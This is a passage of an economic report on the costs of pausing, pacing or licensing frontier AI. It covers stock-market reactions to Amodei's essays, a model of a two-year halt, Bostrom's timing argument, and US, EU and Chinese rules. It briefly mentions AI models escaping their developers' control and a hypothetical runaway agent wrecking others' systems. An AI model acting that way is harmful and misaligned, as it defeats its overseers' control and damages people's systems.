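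He thought the calls for a pause in 2023 had made little sense, because the models then were too weak to teach researchers much about dangerous ones. By 2026 he believed that an extra year or two before AI reached critical capabilities could greatly reduce the risk if researchers used the time well.

In his second essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei rejected a full halt as "both infeasible and undesirable". He didn't want authoritarian states to build powerful AI first, and he thought a halt would deny people great benefits. Instead he outlined a law for companies at or near the frontier, which Parekh (2026) summarises in *AI*. It would require risk assessments, testing by outsiders who could block a model, and evaluators inside each company. A developer would also have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a significantly more capable model to improve the next one. The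 law would stop developers from training or deploying a model whose capabilities had outrun its safety measures.

That last rule could cost developers much more than the wait, because the delay would have no fixed length. A developer would be held up until its model was safe enough.

Anthropic has imposed some of these costs on itself. Besides its 14-day wait, it delayed its next model's pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, by at least six weeks, from November to January. The Straits Times reports that the company used the time to find and fix more than 18,000 security issues. According to Parekh, it also paused the general release of new frontier models and began moving over 100 technical staff to safety and security work. Parekh notes that Amodei calls these steps experiments rather than permanent commitments.

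### The market on 14 September

Altman and Musk had already sided with Amodei when stock markets opened on the Monday after the first essay. Investors treated some AI companies differently from others. The table uses closing prices, except for the cloud companies and Meta.

| Group | Change in share price, 14 September 2026 |
|---|---|
| Chip companies | Nvidia −3.36%, AMD −4.4%, Broadcom −4.77%, Micron −5.25%, Infineon −7.72% |
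| Suppliers of chip-making equipment and materials | ASML −6.1%, Besi −7%, ASM International almost −9%, Aixtron −11.24%, Soitec −12.58% |
| SoftBank, a large investor in OpenAI | −10.7% |
| Cloud companies and Meta, in morning trading | Alphabet almost +2%, Microsoft +1.6%, Meta about +1.4%, Amazon about −1.6% |
| Software companies | Adobe +5.3%, Intuit +5.5%, Autodesk +7.8% |
| S&P 500 index of large American companies | −0.48% |

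Most of the chip prices come from *AI减速论”砸向芯片股，英伟达市值一夜蒸发超1700亿美元* (2026), by the Chinese business outlet Yicai (第一财经). The Amsterdam prices come from ANP's *Chipbedrijven noteren flink lager, AEX sluit met klein verlies* (2026). The figures for SoftBank and the software companies come from Choe's *AI stocks drop, but the rest of Wall Street holds steadier* (2026), and the morning prices come from Roytburg's *Wall Street’s AI doomsday trade is here* (2026).

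Equipment makers fell further than Nvidia, as one would expect if investors feared that chipmakers would expand more slowly.

Nvidia's fall took $176.6 billion off its market value, leaving $5.08 trillion. To remove the effect of the wider market, suppose that Nvidia's b (its usual sensitivity to the market) is 1.8 and that a is zero. These are assumptions, not estimates from Nvidia's past returns. The expected return is then 1.8 × (−0.48%) = −0.87%, and the abnormal return is

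AR = −3.36% − (−0.87%) = −2.49%

That is a loss of about $131 billion. The loss would be $141 billion with a b of 1.4 and $121 billion with a b of 2.2, so the choice of b matters little on such a quiet day.

The formula also wrongly counts part of Nvidia's own fall as a general market movement, because Nvidia is in the index. If Nvidia made up 7% of the S&P 500, it accounted for about half of the index's fall. The rest of the index would then have fallen by only 0.27%, which raises Nvidia's abnormal loss to about $151 billion.

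A pause would cost Nvidia's shareholders more than the $131 billion loss, but how much more depends on how far the essay changed investors' expectations. If it raised the probability they gave to a serious slowdown by five percentage points, the loss implies a full cost of $2.6 trillion, or half the company's value; if it raised the probability by 20 points, the full cost is about $650 billion.

### Why the largest buyers of chips might gain

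Shares in Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta rose that morning, though the companies would seem to have a lot to lose from slower AI. Gil Luria, an analyst at the investment firm D.A. Davidson, explained to Roytburg that hyperscalers could stop adding capacity and collect the returns on what they had already built. Amazon's cash flow similarly rose when it cut back on building warehouses after the pandemic.

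Suppose a cloud company takes in $100 billion a year after running costs and spends $80 billion of it on data centres, leaving $20 billion. If it stops building new ones and spends only $30 billion a year replacing old equipment, it has $70 billion left.

That alone doesn't explain the rise, because any cloud company could have stopped building without Amodei's help. But a company that stops alone may lose its customers to those that carry on. If each company builds partly because the others do, much of the spending only offsets what rivals spend, and all of them can be better off if they stop together. Shareholders gain if the money saved is worth more than the growth given up. Luria likewise thought a slowdown had to include every developer or none.

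Dan Ives, another technology analyst, suggested a different reason, which was that Meta and other developers could catch up if OpenAI and Anthropic slowed down. This wouldn't require anyone to buy fewer chips, and Ives doubted that chip spending was at risk.

The gains at Alphabet and Meta probably lasted until the close. Xinhua's *U.S. stocks sink amid AI slowdown warnings* (2026) reports that communication services, the S&P 500 sector that includes both companies, finished 2.79% higher. Microsoft is in the technology sector, which fell 1.67%, so the sector figures are weak evidence about its shares.

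### What else moved prices that day

Investors had other worries on 14 September. After an attack on a Saudi pipeline, Brent crude oil approached $110 a barrel before closing at $105.68. The yield on ten-year American government bonds briefly reached 5% for the first time in nearly three years, and traders saw an 88% chance that interest rates would rise that Wednesday. Higher interest rates reduce the present value of distant profits, which hurts fast-growing companies most.

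But oil and interest rates can't easily explain why chip shares fell while software shares rose, since both kinds of company depend on future growth. Intuit, Autodesk and Adobe had fallen earlier on fears that AI products would undercut them, and a slowdown would give them more time. This pattern is better evidence than Nvidia's fall alone that investors were reacting to the essay.

SoftBank is a harder case because Altman had said that weekend that OpenAI would probably wait until 2027 to go public, which would delay a large payout to SoftBank regardless of the pace of research.

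Some of the bad news also predated the essay. In July, *Analysis-Among AI crowd, some investors position for slower hyperscaler spending growth* (Masoni, 2026) had described doubts about chipmakers' valuations. In the days before the essay, an Anthropic researcher, Jacob Coxon, resigned, warning that AI might kill everyone, and OpenAI's chief scientist said that no laboratory had solved alignment well enough to keep scaling at full speed. Nvidia's shares fell about 5% in the four trading days before 14 September, and investors may already have been pricing in some chance of a slowdown.

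However, nobody had stopped training AI models, and President Trump had rejected the idea of a slowdown on the Sunday. Luria doubted that the slowdown was real. Nvidia's value had risen by $441.5 billion on 27 August, after it forecast revenue growth of about 70%. That forecast moved its share price much more than the call for a slowdown did.

### A model of a two-year halt

A full halt would be a much larger event. Peter McCluskey, an investor who writes about AI, published a model of one in May 2026 to help protect his savings and to predict how strongly people would oppose a pause. He assumed that an international agency would restrict powerful data centres for two years from the start of 2028, slowing AI progress to a fifth of its normal rate. In his model, spending on training would fall by 90%, although cheaper computing would encourage people to run existing models more. Other high-performance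 computing would slow by 15%. After the pause, regulation would hold progress to half its unrestricted rate.

These were his main estimates:

| Sector | Assumed value before the pause | Immediate change | Change after one year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chips | $8 trillion | −56.2% | −49.5% |
| Hyperscalers | $22 trillion | −34.1% | −23.8% |
| Frontier developers | $3 trillion | −68.9% | −63.9% |
| AI applications | $4 trillion | −43.6% | −34.1% |
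| Companies outside AI | $35 trillion | −12.0% | −0.6% |
| Total | $72 trillion | −27.8% | −17.6% |

McCluskey expected part of the immediate falls to come from panic and from forced sales by people who had borrowed to buy shares. He expected companies outside AI to then recover almost completely, partly because a pause would mean lower interest rates. He forecast rates of about 7% in 2029 with a pause and 11% without one, because AI companies would otherwise compete for huge amounts of capital. A profit of $100 due in ten years is worth $51 today at 7% but only $35 at 11%.

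McCluskey called some of his assumptions fairly arbitrary and showed how the result changed with them:

| Assumption | Values tried | Immediate change in the S&P 500 |
|---|---|---|
| How central AI is to economic growth | Low, medium, high | −22.5%, −27.8%, −31.8% |
| How much of AI's value needs new training runs | Low, medium, high | −22.2%, −27.8%, −31.2% |
| Strictness of regulation after the pause | Weak, moderate, aggressive | −24.5%, −27.8%, −30.3% |
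| Growth in available computing power | 40% a year, 63% falling to 40%, 80% | −24.1%, −27.8%, −30.8% |
| Length of the pause | 1 year, 2 years, 4 years | −27.5%, −27.8%, −29.6% |

The fall is 18.9% if AI is less central and less dependent on new training runs, and 35.9% if it is highly central and highly dependent on them. The range would be wider if other assumptions also changed.

In the model, the length of the pause has little effect on investors' losses, partly because the lasting regulation that follows costs them a great deal however long the pause was. AI revenue in the main scenario is $1.8 trillion lower over the two years of the pause, but $543 trillion lower over the whole period to 2040, so more than 99% of the loss comes after the pause has ended. Growth resumes from only half the revenue there would otherwise have been, and the new rules then slow it. These figures therefore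 don't show what a pause would cost without later regulation.

McCluskey's figure of about $840 trillion for the implied loss of market value in the AI sector also can't be right, because shareholders can't lose more than they own and all the companies in his table are worth $72 trillion combined. The figure is 7.5 times his estimate of the present value of the lost revenue, $112 trillion, so he may have multiplied that estimate by a ratio of share price to yearly sales. This would count future revenue twice, because a present value already includes the revenue of every year. Even the $112 trillion exceeds the companies' combined value, and it is revenue rather than profit. It also depends on AI sales reaching $200 trillion in 2040, which is more than the world economy produces in a year today.

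His percentages for each sector imply a $20 trillion loss, so they don't depend directly on the impossible figure. But investors in his scenario either didn't expect most of that AI revenue or expected little profit from it, so it is hard to see how losing it in a pause could cost them so much.

### Comparing the model with September

If Nvidia represents the chip sector, the September reaction gives a rough test of McCluskey's estimates. If a two-year halt would cost chip shareholders 56.2%, Nvidia's abnormal return of −2.49% is consistent with a 4.4 percentage point rise in the probability of a halt (56.2% × 0.044 ≈ 2.5%). The same rise should have cut hyperscalers' shares by about 1.5% (34.1% × 0.044).

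Amazon fell by about that much. Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta rose, and the simple average of the four was a gain of almost 1%. Companies outside AI should have fallen by about 0.5%, yet more shares in the S&P 500 rose than fell, despite the news about oil and interest rates.

This is evidence against the size of his estimate for hyperscalers, and perhaps its direction. But Amodei had proposed a slower pace, under which data centres could keep running and customers could keep buying better models. Under McCluskey's halt, an agency would restrict the data centres. Hyperscalers might gain from a mild slowdown that let them spend less, but lose from a strict halt that ended most of their growth. The model correctly ranked chip companies' losses above those of hyperscalers and of companies outside AI. The largest loss it predicted, for frontier developers, is harder to check because neither OpenAI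 nor Anthropic had yet sold shares to the public.

### The price of a short wait

A simple formula gives a ceiling on what one short delay costs a growing developer. If everything the company does happens d years later, its revenue on any date is what it would otherwise have been d years earlier. The revenue it forgoes is

R × (1 − e^(−gd))

where R is the yearly revenue it would have had on that date and g is its growth rate. For a company that doubles its revenue every year, g is 0.693, the natural logarithm of 2. A delay of 75 days, the middle of Amodei's range, is 0.205 years, so the company forgoes about 13%. If it would have been earning $100 billion a year, it earns $87 billion.

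| Delay | Revenue forgone by a company that doubles every year |
|---|---|
| 14 days | 2.6% |
| 42 days | 7.7% |
| 60 days | 10.8% |
| 75 days | 13.3% |
| 90 days | 15.7% |
| 1 year | 50% |
| 2 years | 75% |

The true cost of one wait should be lower. Amodei's rule would not stop a developer from selling the new model while it waited, and researchers could keep using the previous one. The company would also save some running costs, so it would lose less profit than revenue. If its growth later levelled off, its revenue would catch up with what it would have been without the wait.

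Several waits in a row add up, however. *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) tested the proposal in a model of AI progress from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. A 60-day wait after each new AI model delayed superintelligence by 126 days, and a 14-day wait delayed it by 37 days. The delays are short because research continues with an AI model that is only slightly worse. If a developer's revenue fell behind by the same amounts, it would forgo about 21% of that revenue with 60-day waits and 7% with 14-day waits.

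Amodei hoped for an extra year or two, but a 60-day wait would provide only about a third of a year. The wait costs developers little largely because it slows them so little. If the other parts of his plan caused a delay of a year or two, then by the same formula a developer would lose half to three quarters of its revenue, and chipmakers would lose revenue too.

Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, considers even the principle inadequate. He compares AI development to driving at 90 km/h in thick fog near the Grand Canyon, where the only safe course is to stop, and likens Anthropic's 14-day wait to slowing to 85 km/h.

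A company that waits alone also risks losing customers to rivals. According to Parekh, Amodei notes the leading American developers are rarely more than a few months apart. If Anthropic led by three months, its six-week delay would use up nearly half that lead. Reuters suggests this pressure is why Anthropic chose 14 days, although Amodei recommends at least 60.

Anthropic's shares were nevertheless up about 8% in early trading on 30 November, the day it announced these delays. Investors may have expected the delays to cost little, or may have liked the prospect of a law that would bind competitors. But the company had been listed for less than a month and its share price had been unsteady, so there were too few earlier returns to estimate how the shares normally moved with the market.

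### Patients and other users

A pause delays better products for users. The largest possible losses are medical, and one can estimate them by multiplying the yearly benefit by the length of the delay and by the share of the benefit that needs new frontier models. Suppose AI would lead to a cure for a disease that kills 100,000 people a year. If the cure comes 75 days late, about 20,500 more people die. If there is an even chance that the cure depends on a new frontier model, the expected number of extra deaths is about 10,300.

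Nobody has a good estimate of the share of AI's value that depends on new training runs. In *How much "benefit" does a pause/pace cost us?*, Guthmann (2026) asked how much economic growth and capability people would forgo if frontier training stopped but they could still fine-tune existing models, improve the software around them and reorganise companies to use them. He had not seen a strong analysis of this question. McCluskey had no estimate of the share either, so he tried low, medium and high values in his model.

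A halt would probably hurt some users more than others. A small business that has barely begun to use AI could keep gaining from existing models for years, and a halt might help it by making computing cheaper. A patient whose disease is too hard for today's models would have to wait out the whole delay. A well-designed halt could exempt medical models, but a general-purpose model that is good at biology may be the kind regulators fear.

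The philosopher Nick Bostrom made a much stronger argument for speed in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026). He considers only people already alive, and compares building superintelligence to risky surgery for an otherwise fatal condition. Without superintelligence, everyone alive today will die, mostly of disease or old age. Superintelligence might prevent that, so on these terms even a large risk of catastrophe can be worth taking.

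Suppose a person expects to live another 40 years without superintelligence and another 1,000 years if it is developed and goes well. If developing it carries a 90% chance of immediate death, the person still gets an average of 100 more years, which is more than the 40 they would get without it. The break-even risk is 96%, because 4% of 1,000 years is 40 years.

This result depends almost entirely on the 1,000-year figure. If superintelligence added only 20 years to the person's life, the break-even risk would be 33%. With the same 20 extra years, an 80-year-old who expects to live another eight years should accept a risk of up to 71%, while a child who expects another 75 should accept at most 21%. People with fewer years left, because of age or illness, therefore have more to lose from a pause and less to lose from haste.

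Someone who accepts the gamble may still have reason to delay it. About 60 million of the world's 8 billion people die each year, or 0.75%. If superintelligence would have saved all of them, waiting a year lowers the average chance of survival for people now alive by about 0.75 percentage points. Waiting is still better for them as a group if a year of safety research reduces the risk of catastrophe by more than that. If Amodei is right that a year or two could greatly reduce the risk, waiting would easily meet that test. Bostrom himself concludes that it would often be best to develop the capability quickly and then pause briefly before full deployment, but he warns that a badly designed pause could do more harm than good.

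Several objections apply even if Bostrom's arithmetic is right. He deliberately leaves out later generations, who would never live if there were a catastrophe. When he did count them, in *Astronomical Waste* (2003), he concluded that reducing the risk of extinction by one percentage point could justify a delay of more than ten million years. Many people would refuse a high risk of death for a chance at a very long life, and a fast race would expose them to that risk without their consent. And if catastrophe is likely, delay is a benefit in itself, since everyone would live a little longer before it.

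### Workers who might gain time

Some people who compete with AI would be better off during a pause. Suppose a translator earning $60,000 a year would lose that job to a new model and find another at $45,000. A two-year pause is worth $30,000 to this translator, plus the value of the time to retrain. The employer loses about the same amount if the model would have done the work for $45,000 a year, and more if the model would have been cheaper. The employer's loss is partly a transfer to the translator and partly a net loss, because a person does work that a machine could have done for less.

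A pause on new models would not protect workers whom existing models can replace. It could eliminate jobs in chip factories and on construction sites, and workers whom better AI would have made more productive might miss a pay rise. Still, McCluskey expected fear of job losses to create much of the political pressure for a strong pause. Workers could apply that pressure by voting, even though Olson would expect such a large and scattered group to organise badly.

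### Do the positions follow the costs?

Huang, the head of Nvidia, opposed a slowdown and had the clearest financial reason to do so. On the day Nvidia lost $177 billion, he praised Coxon's courage in speaking out but said the panic had created a false choice between fast innovation and safety, according to 第一财经. A week earlier he had proposed using more AI to defend against AI attacks, which would increase demand for Nvidia's chips. His financial interest doesn't make him wrong, but it gives him a reason to say these things whether or not they are true.

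The supporters' motives are harder to infer. Parekh reports that Altman, Musk, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Satya Nadella of Microsoft all backed Amodei within hours. If Anthropic was ahead, its rivals stood to gain from a slowdown that gave them time to catch up. Shares in Alphabet and Microsoft, which are also hyperscalers, rose. But shares in Musk's SpaceX fell 2%, and OpenAI's investors face a longer wait for their money. *Tech leaders take opposing positions on AI slowdown* (Gonzalez, 2026) reports that Altman went further than the others by calling for a compact between Washington and Beijing.

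Amodei's position is the hardest to explain by what he stands to lose, because a leader usually loses most from a pause. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, is suspicious because Anthropic was winning the race and preparing to sell shares to the public when Amodei proposed rules for the whole industry. Karpf also doubts that AI companies should police themselves. A leader could gain from rules that kept it ahead or that smaller rivals found hard to meet. But Anthropic has also delayed its own next model and its releases, and it loses something by doing so if no other company does the same. These delays are better evidence of sincerity than the essays, though they are short and Anthropic can end them.

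Employees' views are informative for the same reason. In July, 1,134 staff of AI companies asked the American government for ways to slow AI if necessary (Stan, 2026, *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI*). Many of them probably own shares in their employers and would lose money from a halt.

Neither Trump nor Sacks would obviously bear any of the costs. Trump argued that the United States was ahead of China and that "whoever wins with AI wins". A pause that bound only American companies would reduce that lead, but Amodei had proposed talks with China together with continued export controls. Sacks, the investor who built the administration's hands-off approach to AI, told the leading companies to slow down without asking permission (Saunders 2026, *AIPolitics 29*). He was right that Anthropic could act alone, and it did. But his answer doesn't help with a joint slowdown, which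 competition law may forbid and which any company outside the agreement could exploit.

### What has happened since September

No government has required a pause or a waiting period. Trump's opposition is an obvious reason, and the order of events suggests that he was not reacting to the fall in share prices or Huang's remarks that Monday. He rejected a slowdown on Sunday 13 September, before the markets opened, and had dismissed fears of extinction the previous Thursday, two days before Amodei's essay. Chip companies may have influenced him earlier in private. House Speaker Mike Johnson also opposed a moratorium that Sunday and said that companies were responsible for making AI safe.

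The milder parts of the plan have made more progress. Anthropic agreed in October to an independent assessment by METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, and outside evaluators have begun work inside the company. Amodei writes that a White House accord on superintelligence recommended similar steps for the rest of the industry, and that the United States has set up a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents. Altman said in September that OpenAI was collaborating with Anthropic and Google. Chipmakers and cloud companies had little reason to oppose these measures, which cost them almost nothing.

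*Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* (Terry, 2026) describes the reception of the November proposals outside Anthropic as chilly. Members of Congress have drafted bills that would let the government block dangerous models, but none has passed. Parekh's follow-up post reports that Democrats will control both houses from January 2027, and that Huang was due to appear before the Senate Banking Committee on 3 December, after private briefings with two House committees. A waiting period would cost Nvidia little, so if Huang lobbies hard against one, he probably expects stricter limits to follow.

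## Licensing: developers, new entrants and users who wait

Applying for a licence needn't cost a developer much. The cost depends mainly on how much evidence the regulator requires and how long it takes to decide. Users also lose if a better model reaches them late.

### From disclosure to permission

California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act rely on disclosure, and neither law lets the state delay a release. Illinois has enacted similar legislation, according to the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026).

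The EU AI Act requires more. Since August 2025, companies that offer general-purpose models in the EU have had to document them, summarise their training data and adopt a copyright policy. The Act presumes that a model trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP poses a "systemic risk". Its developer must also notify the European Commission, test the model, reduce the dangers it finds and protect the weights from theft. The developer doesn't need approval before release, but the Commission can later order it to restrict or withdraw the model, and can fine it up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

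China goes further still, and since August 2023 has required companies to pass a security assessment and register before offering the public a generative AI service that could influence public opinion. The Chinese term for this registration means "filing", but it works much like a licence because a company can't lawfully launch without it.

The United States has no federal licensing law for AI. An executive order of June 2026 invited developers to let security agencies review their most cyber-capable models for 30 days, but the agencies cannot approve or block a launch (Tech Times, *Trump AI Order Creates Voluntary 30-Day Review Window for Frontier Models*, 2026). The White House settled the details in August but had not published them a month later, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. Conner's *The Many Open Questions* (2026) calls the result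 a de facto licensing system and notes that outsiders can't tell which models it covers.

| Rule | Who must obey | Before release | Can officials stop a release? |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 and RAISE | Developers above 10²⁶ FLOP, mainly those with revenue over $500 million | Publish a safety plan and information about the model | No |
| EU AI Act, general-purpose models | All providers, with extra duties above 10²⁵ FLOP | Document the model and, above the threshold, test it and reduce dangers | Not in advance, but the Commission can order a withdrawal |
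| White House framework | Developers that volunteer | Give agencies 30 days to review the model | Not formally |
| China's registration | Public services that could influence opinion | Pass a security assessment and register | Yes |

### The three federal bills

By early December 2026, members of Congress had written three serious bills on frontier AI. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) finds that all three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up a system of evaluations and let the government block dangerous models. The bills differ in how much a developer must do before releasing a model.

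| | FRONTIER Act (revised) | MONITOR Act | SAFE AI Act (discussion draft) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sponsors | Lori Trahan (D) | Adam Schiff (D) | Don Beyer (D), Sara Jacobs (D), Celeste Maloy (R) |
| Approval needed for every covered release | No | Yes | No, but models must meet government standards |
| Who tests | Independent organisations | Independent organisations | Government evaluators inside the companies |
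| Binding federal safety standards | No | Set through approval | Yes |
| Special feature | Least prescriptive | Full licensing | Liability to third parties, and limits on the pace of development |
| Stronger state laws | Stay in force | Stay in force | Stay in force |

Under the July version of the FRONTIER Act, any developer that trained a model above 10²⁶ FLOP would have to publish transparency reports and report incidents. A developer with $50 million in revenue and $1 billion in AI development spending over three years would also have to register, publish a safety framework and pay for an independent audit every year. According to a summary from the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan (2026), a new Under Secretary of Commerce could raise these thresholds and would license the auditors, though not the models.

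Schiff's MONITOR Act, introduced on 3 December, would license the models themselves. The SAFE AI Act might still burden developers more, because its evaluators would test a model before the company used it internally, as well as before public release. A failed test could delay the developer's own research. The SAFE AI Act's regulator could also limit how fast capabilities grow, which is a form of pause.

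The SAFE AI Act would also fine companies that break its rules, according to *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, 2026). The Commerce Secretary could issue emergency orders almost as soon as the bill became law, but most of the other measures would start 18 months after that. If the bill became law in March 2027, most developers' duties would begin in September 2028.

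### What the rules in force cost

SB 53 has applied for less than a year and RAISE doesn't take effect until January 2027, so the best estimates come from similar rules. The Bureau of Industry and Security expected its proposed federal reporting rule to take 5,000 hours a year across all the companies it covered. If a single company needed all 5,000 hours to comply with SB 53, and its staff and lawyers cost $150 an hour, it would spend $750,000 a year. That is about 0.5% of the $140 million cost of a 10²⁶ FLOP training run, and 0.05% of the $1.4 billion cost of a 10²⁷ FLOP run. Trade groups called the Bureau's figure too low, but even if the true number were ten times as high, the paperwork would cost about 0.5% as much as the larger run.

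Published European estimates of compliance costs don't fit frontier models. *Computational Compliance for AI Regulation* (Marino and Lane, 2026) repeats the estimate that complying with the AI Act could take up to 17% of a system's cost, and cites another of up to €400,000 for some systems. The 17% comes from a Commission study that predates the Act's duties for general-purpose models. The study's costs were mostly hours spent on tasks such as record-keeping, which don't grow in proportion to computing power, so 17% of a $140 million training run, or $24 million, is probably too high an estimate. The €400,000 would be about 0.3% of the same run.

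These numbers support Belfield's argument that compliance would be a small fraction of the cost of frontier development. He adds that companies already assess risks before an expensive training run, so showing the assessment to a government shouldn't add much cost. That is right for disclosure rules but less clear for approval rules, because a regulator may require tests that the company wouldn't otherwise have run, and the company can't launch until they are finished.

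Anthropic says it is moving more than 100 staff to safety and security. If each costs $1 million a year, the move costs over $100 million a year, far more than SB 53's paperwork plausibly could. But Anthropic chose to make the move, so this spending belongs in the baseline and isn't a cost of the law.

### Paperwork, testing, delay and liability

This hypothetical example compares the costs of an approval rule. A developer has spent $1.4 billion on a training run, and the new model would bring in an extra $2 billion a year after running costs.

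| Cost | Assumption | Amount | Share of the training run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paperwork | 5,000 hours at $150 | $0.75 million | 0.05% |
| Testing | 50 specialists for three months at $500,000 a year each, plus $10 million of computing | $16 million | 1.2% |
| Liability | A 1-in-1,000 chance of paying $10 billion | $10 million | 0.7% |
| Delay of 30 days | $2 billion a year | $164 million | 12% |
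| Delay of 90 days | $2 billion a year | $493 million | 35% |

Delay is by far the largest cost of licensing, and a one-month wait costs about ten times as much as the testing. A disclosure rule imposes no wait, so testing is likely to be the largest cost for any developer that wouldn't otherwise have tested.

The liability figure is the least certain. If the chance of a $10 billion payment were 1.6% instead of 0.1%, liability would cost as much as the 30-day delay. Unlike the other costs, liability payments go to the victims. If a runaway AI agent wrecked someone's systems, the SAFE AI Act would make the developer bear the loss instead of the victim. Most of the cost is therefore a transfer, apart from legal fees and any useful products that developers abandon out of caution.

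The length of the delay depends on how many evaluators the regulator has. If five developers each submit four models a year and a team of evaluators needs 30 days for each model, one team can finish about 12 of the 20, and the queue lengthens every year. Two teams can handle them all. A deadline prevents the queue but can weaken the requirement. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026), an American think tank, examined a plan under which developers could release a model if the government's evaluators ran out of time, and concluded that the requirement would have force only in proportion to the evaluators' capacity. Under that plan, an understaffed office would put little burden on developers but would also stop few dangerous models.

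### Would licensing protect incumbents?

High thresholds weaken the argument, often made by critics, that established companies want licensing because it keeps newcomers out. A start-up with $20 million in revenue that adapts someone else's model falls below every threshold in SB 53, RAISE and the July FRONTIER Act. The sponsors wanted this result. A supporter quoted by the office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, the Republican who led the July version with Trahan, said tying coverage to spending would let smaller innovators avoid unnecessary red tape.

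Only newcomers rich enough to compete at the frontier are at risk. A company that had just reached the July bill's threshold, with revenue of $50 million a year and development spending of $333 million a year, would still be far too small to face the heavier duties in SB 53. If the federal audit and reports cost it $5 million a year, that would be 10% of its revenue but only 1.5% of its development spending. Investors already paying $333 million a year would probably not withdraw over another $5 million.

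Delay is more dangerous to such a company. If it has to wait three months for permission to release its first important model, it spends another $83 million with few sales to cover it. An established developer loses more money in the same wait, but it can keep selling its previous model. An approval rule could therefore protect established developers even if applications were free.

Rules that only some companies can read have a similar effect, because a small laboratory can't prepare for tests it hasn't seen. Stan (2026), in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage*, reports that large companies saw the White House's review framework before it was public, while open-source developers were largely left out.

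Large developers disagree about regulation, partly because it would cost some of them more than others. A company that already publishes safety plans and hires outside testers loses little from a law that requires both, and it gains if less careful rivals have to spend more. It also saves money if one federal law replaces several state ones. A company that publishes its model weights has more to fear from liability. Venture capital firms such as Andreessen Horowitz own shares in many young companies, so they have reason to oppose rules that would burden a start-up that grew to compete with OpenAI, even if today's start-ups would be exempt.

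Anthropic's draft bill is a good test of its motives. In October 2026, Politico obtained the draft, which Anthropic had been showing to members of Congress. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026) summarises the terms. The government could block a model only if it posed a foreseeable, imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage, or of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people. The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control. Developers could pay their own evaluators as long as the payment didn't depend on the results. The bill would also override some state laws.

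In *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, Hashim (2026) argues that Anthropic's draft bill is much weaker than the FRONTIER Act and could make a dangerous model legally harder to stop than it already was. On that reading, Anthropic asked for regulation partly to limit it. But the bill would also have placed duties on Anthropic that no federal law then imposed. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* that after safety advocates who wanted a stricter law attacked the bill, the company said it would revise it.

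### China's registration record

China's experience is the best available evidence on whether an approval rule for AI keeps newcomers out. The Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator, had registered 64 generative AI services by the end of 2023 and 302 by the end of 2024. The first group, in August 2023, included the technology giants Baidu and ByteDance but also the start-ups Zhipu, MiniMax and Baichuan, the last of which was about four months old.

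China's 2023 rules set no filing fee, so a company's main burdens are preparation and waiting. A 2024 technical standard requires the company to have a bank of at least 2,000 test questions, and at least 90% of the answers sampled must be acceptable. The service must also refuse at least 95% of the questions on a list of forbidden ones, while wrongly refusing no more than 5% of those on a list of permitted ones. Much of this work serves censorship, so it is a poor guide to the cost of testing for biological or cyber risks. China's older rules on algorithms give officials 30 working days to register a complete application, but applicants for generative AI services commonly wait several months because officials can test the service and ask for changes.

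So registration didn't close the market to Chinese start-ups. It may have helped Chinese companies as a group compete against foreign ones. Apple, for example, launched Apple Intelligence in the United States in October 2024, but a year later its customers in mainland China were still waiting for regulators to clear the features. We can't tell from the list how much of this protection is due to registration, because China already blocked many foreign websites and OpenAI doesn't offer ChatGPT there. The list also leaves out companies that never applied.

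### What drug approval suggests

Drug approval is the longest-running comparison for AI licensing, as the United States has required proof that new drugs work since 1962. A company applying to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) with clinical data paid a fee of about $4.7 million in the 2026 fiscal year. After a 60-day initial check, the FDA aims to decide on a standard application for a new drug within ten months and a priority one within six.

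The fee is tiny compared with the cost of producing the evidence. Wouters, McKee and Luyten (2020) studied 63 new drugs and estimated a median development cost of $985 million, including failed trials and the cost of capital. The fee is less than 0.5% of that. Some trials would happen even without the FDA, because doctors and insurers also want to know whether a drug works. But if AI regulators demanded comparable evidence, testing could easily replace delay as the largest cost.

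Drug regulation seems to have favoured large companies. Thomas (1990), in *Regulation and Firm Size*, found that small American drug makers' research productivity fell drastically after the 1962 law. Large firms' productivity fell only moderately, and they more than made up for it with sales gained from weaker competition. Small companies still discover many new drugs, but they often sell or license them to bigger companies before the most expensive trials. An AI start-up under a strict licensing rule might similarly have to sell itself to Google or Microsoft.

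Drug approval also shows that more money can shorten the wait. Congress introduced fees on drug companies in 1992 so that the FDA could hire more reviewers. According to the Government Accountability Office, the median approval time for standard new drugs fell from about 27 months in 1993 to 14 months in 2001. Philipson, Berndt and colleagues (2008) estimated that faster reviews saved patients between 140,000 and 310,000 years of life, while drugs approved under the faster system and later withdrawn cost at most about 56,000. These estimates favour faster review, but they aren't evidence against requiring review.

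Delay is more expensive for AI developers than for drug companies. A patent protects a drug for years, while leading AI developers are often only a few months apart, so a ten-month review could last longer than a model's whole lead. Mistakenly approving an AI model is also worse for the public than mistakenly approving a drug, because a dangerous model could harm people who never used it, whereas a bad drug mainly harms the people who take it.

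### What users lose by waiting

At the end of March 2023, Italy's data protection authority ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italians' personal data. OpenAI blocked ChatGPT in the country for about four weeks and restored it after adding privacy notices and age checks.

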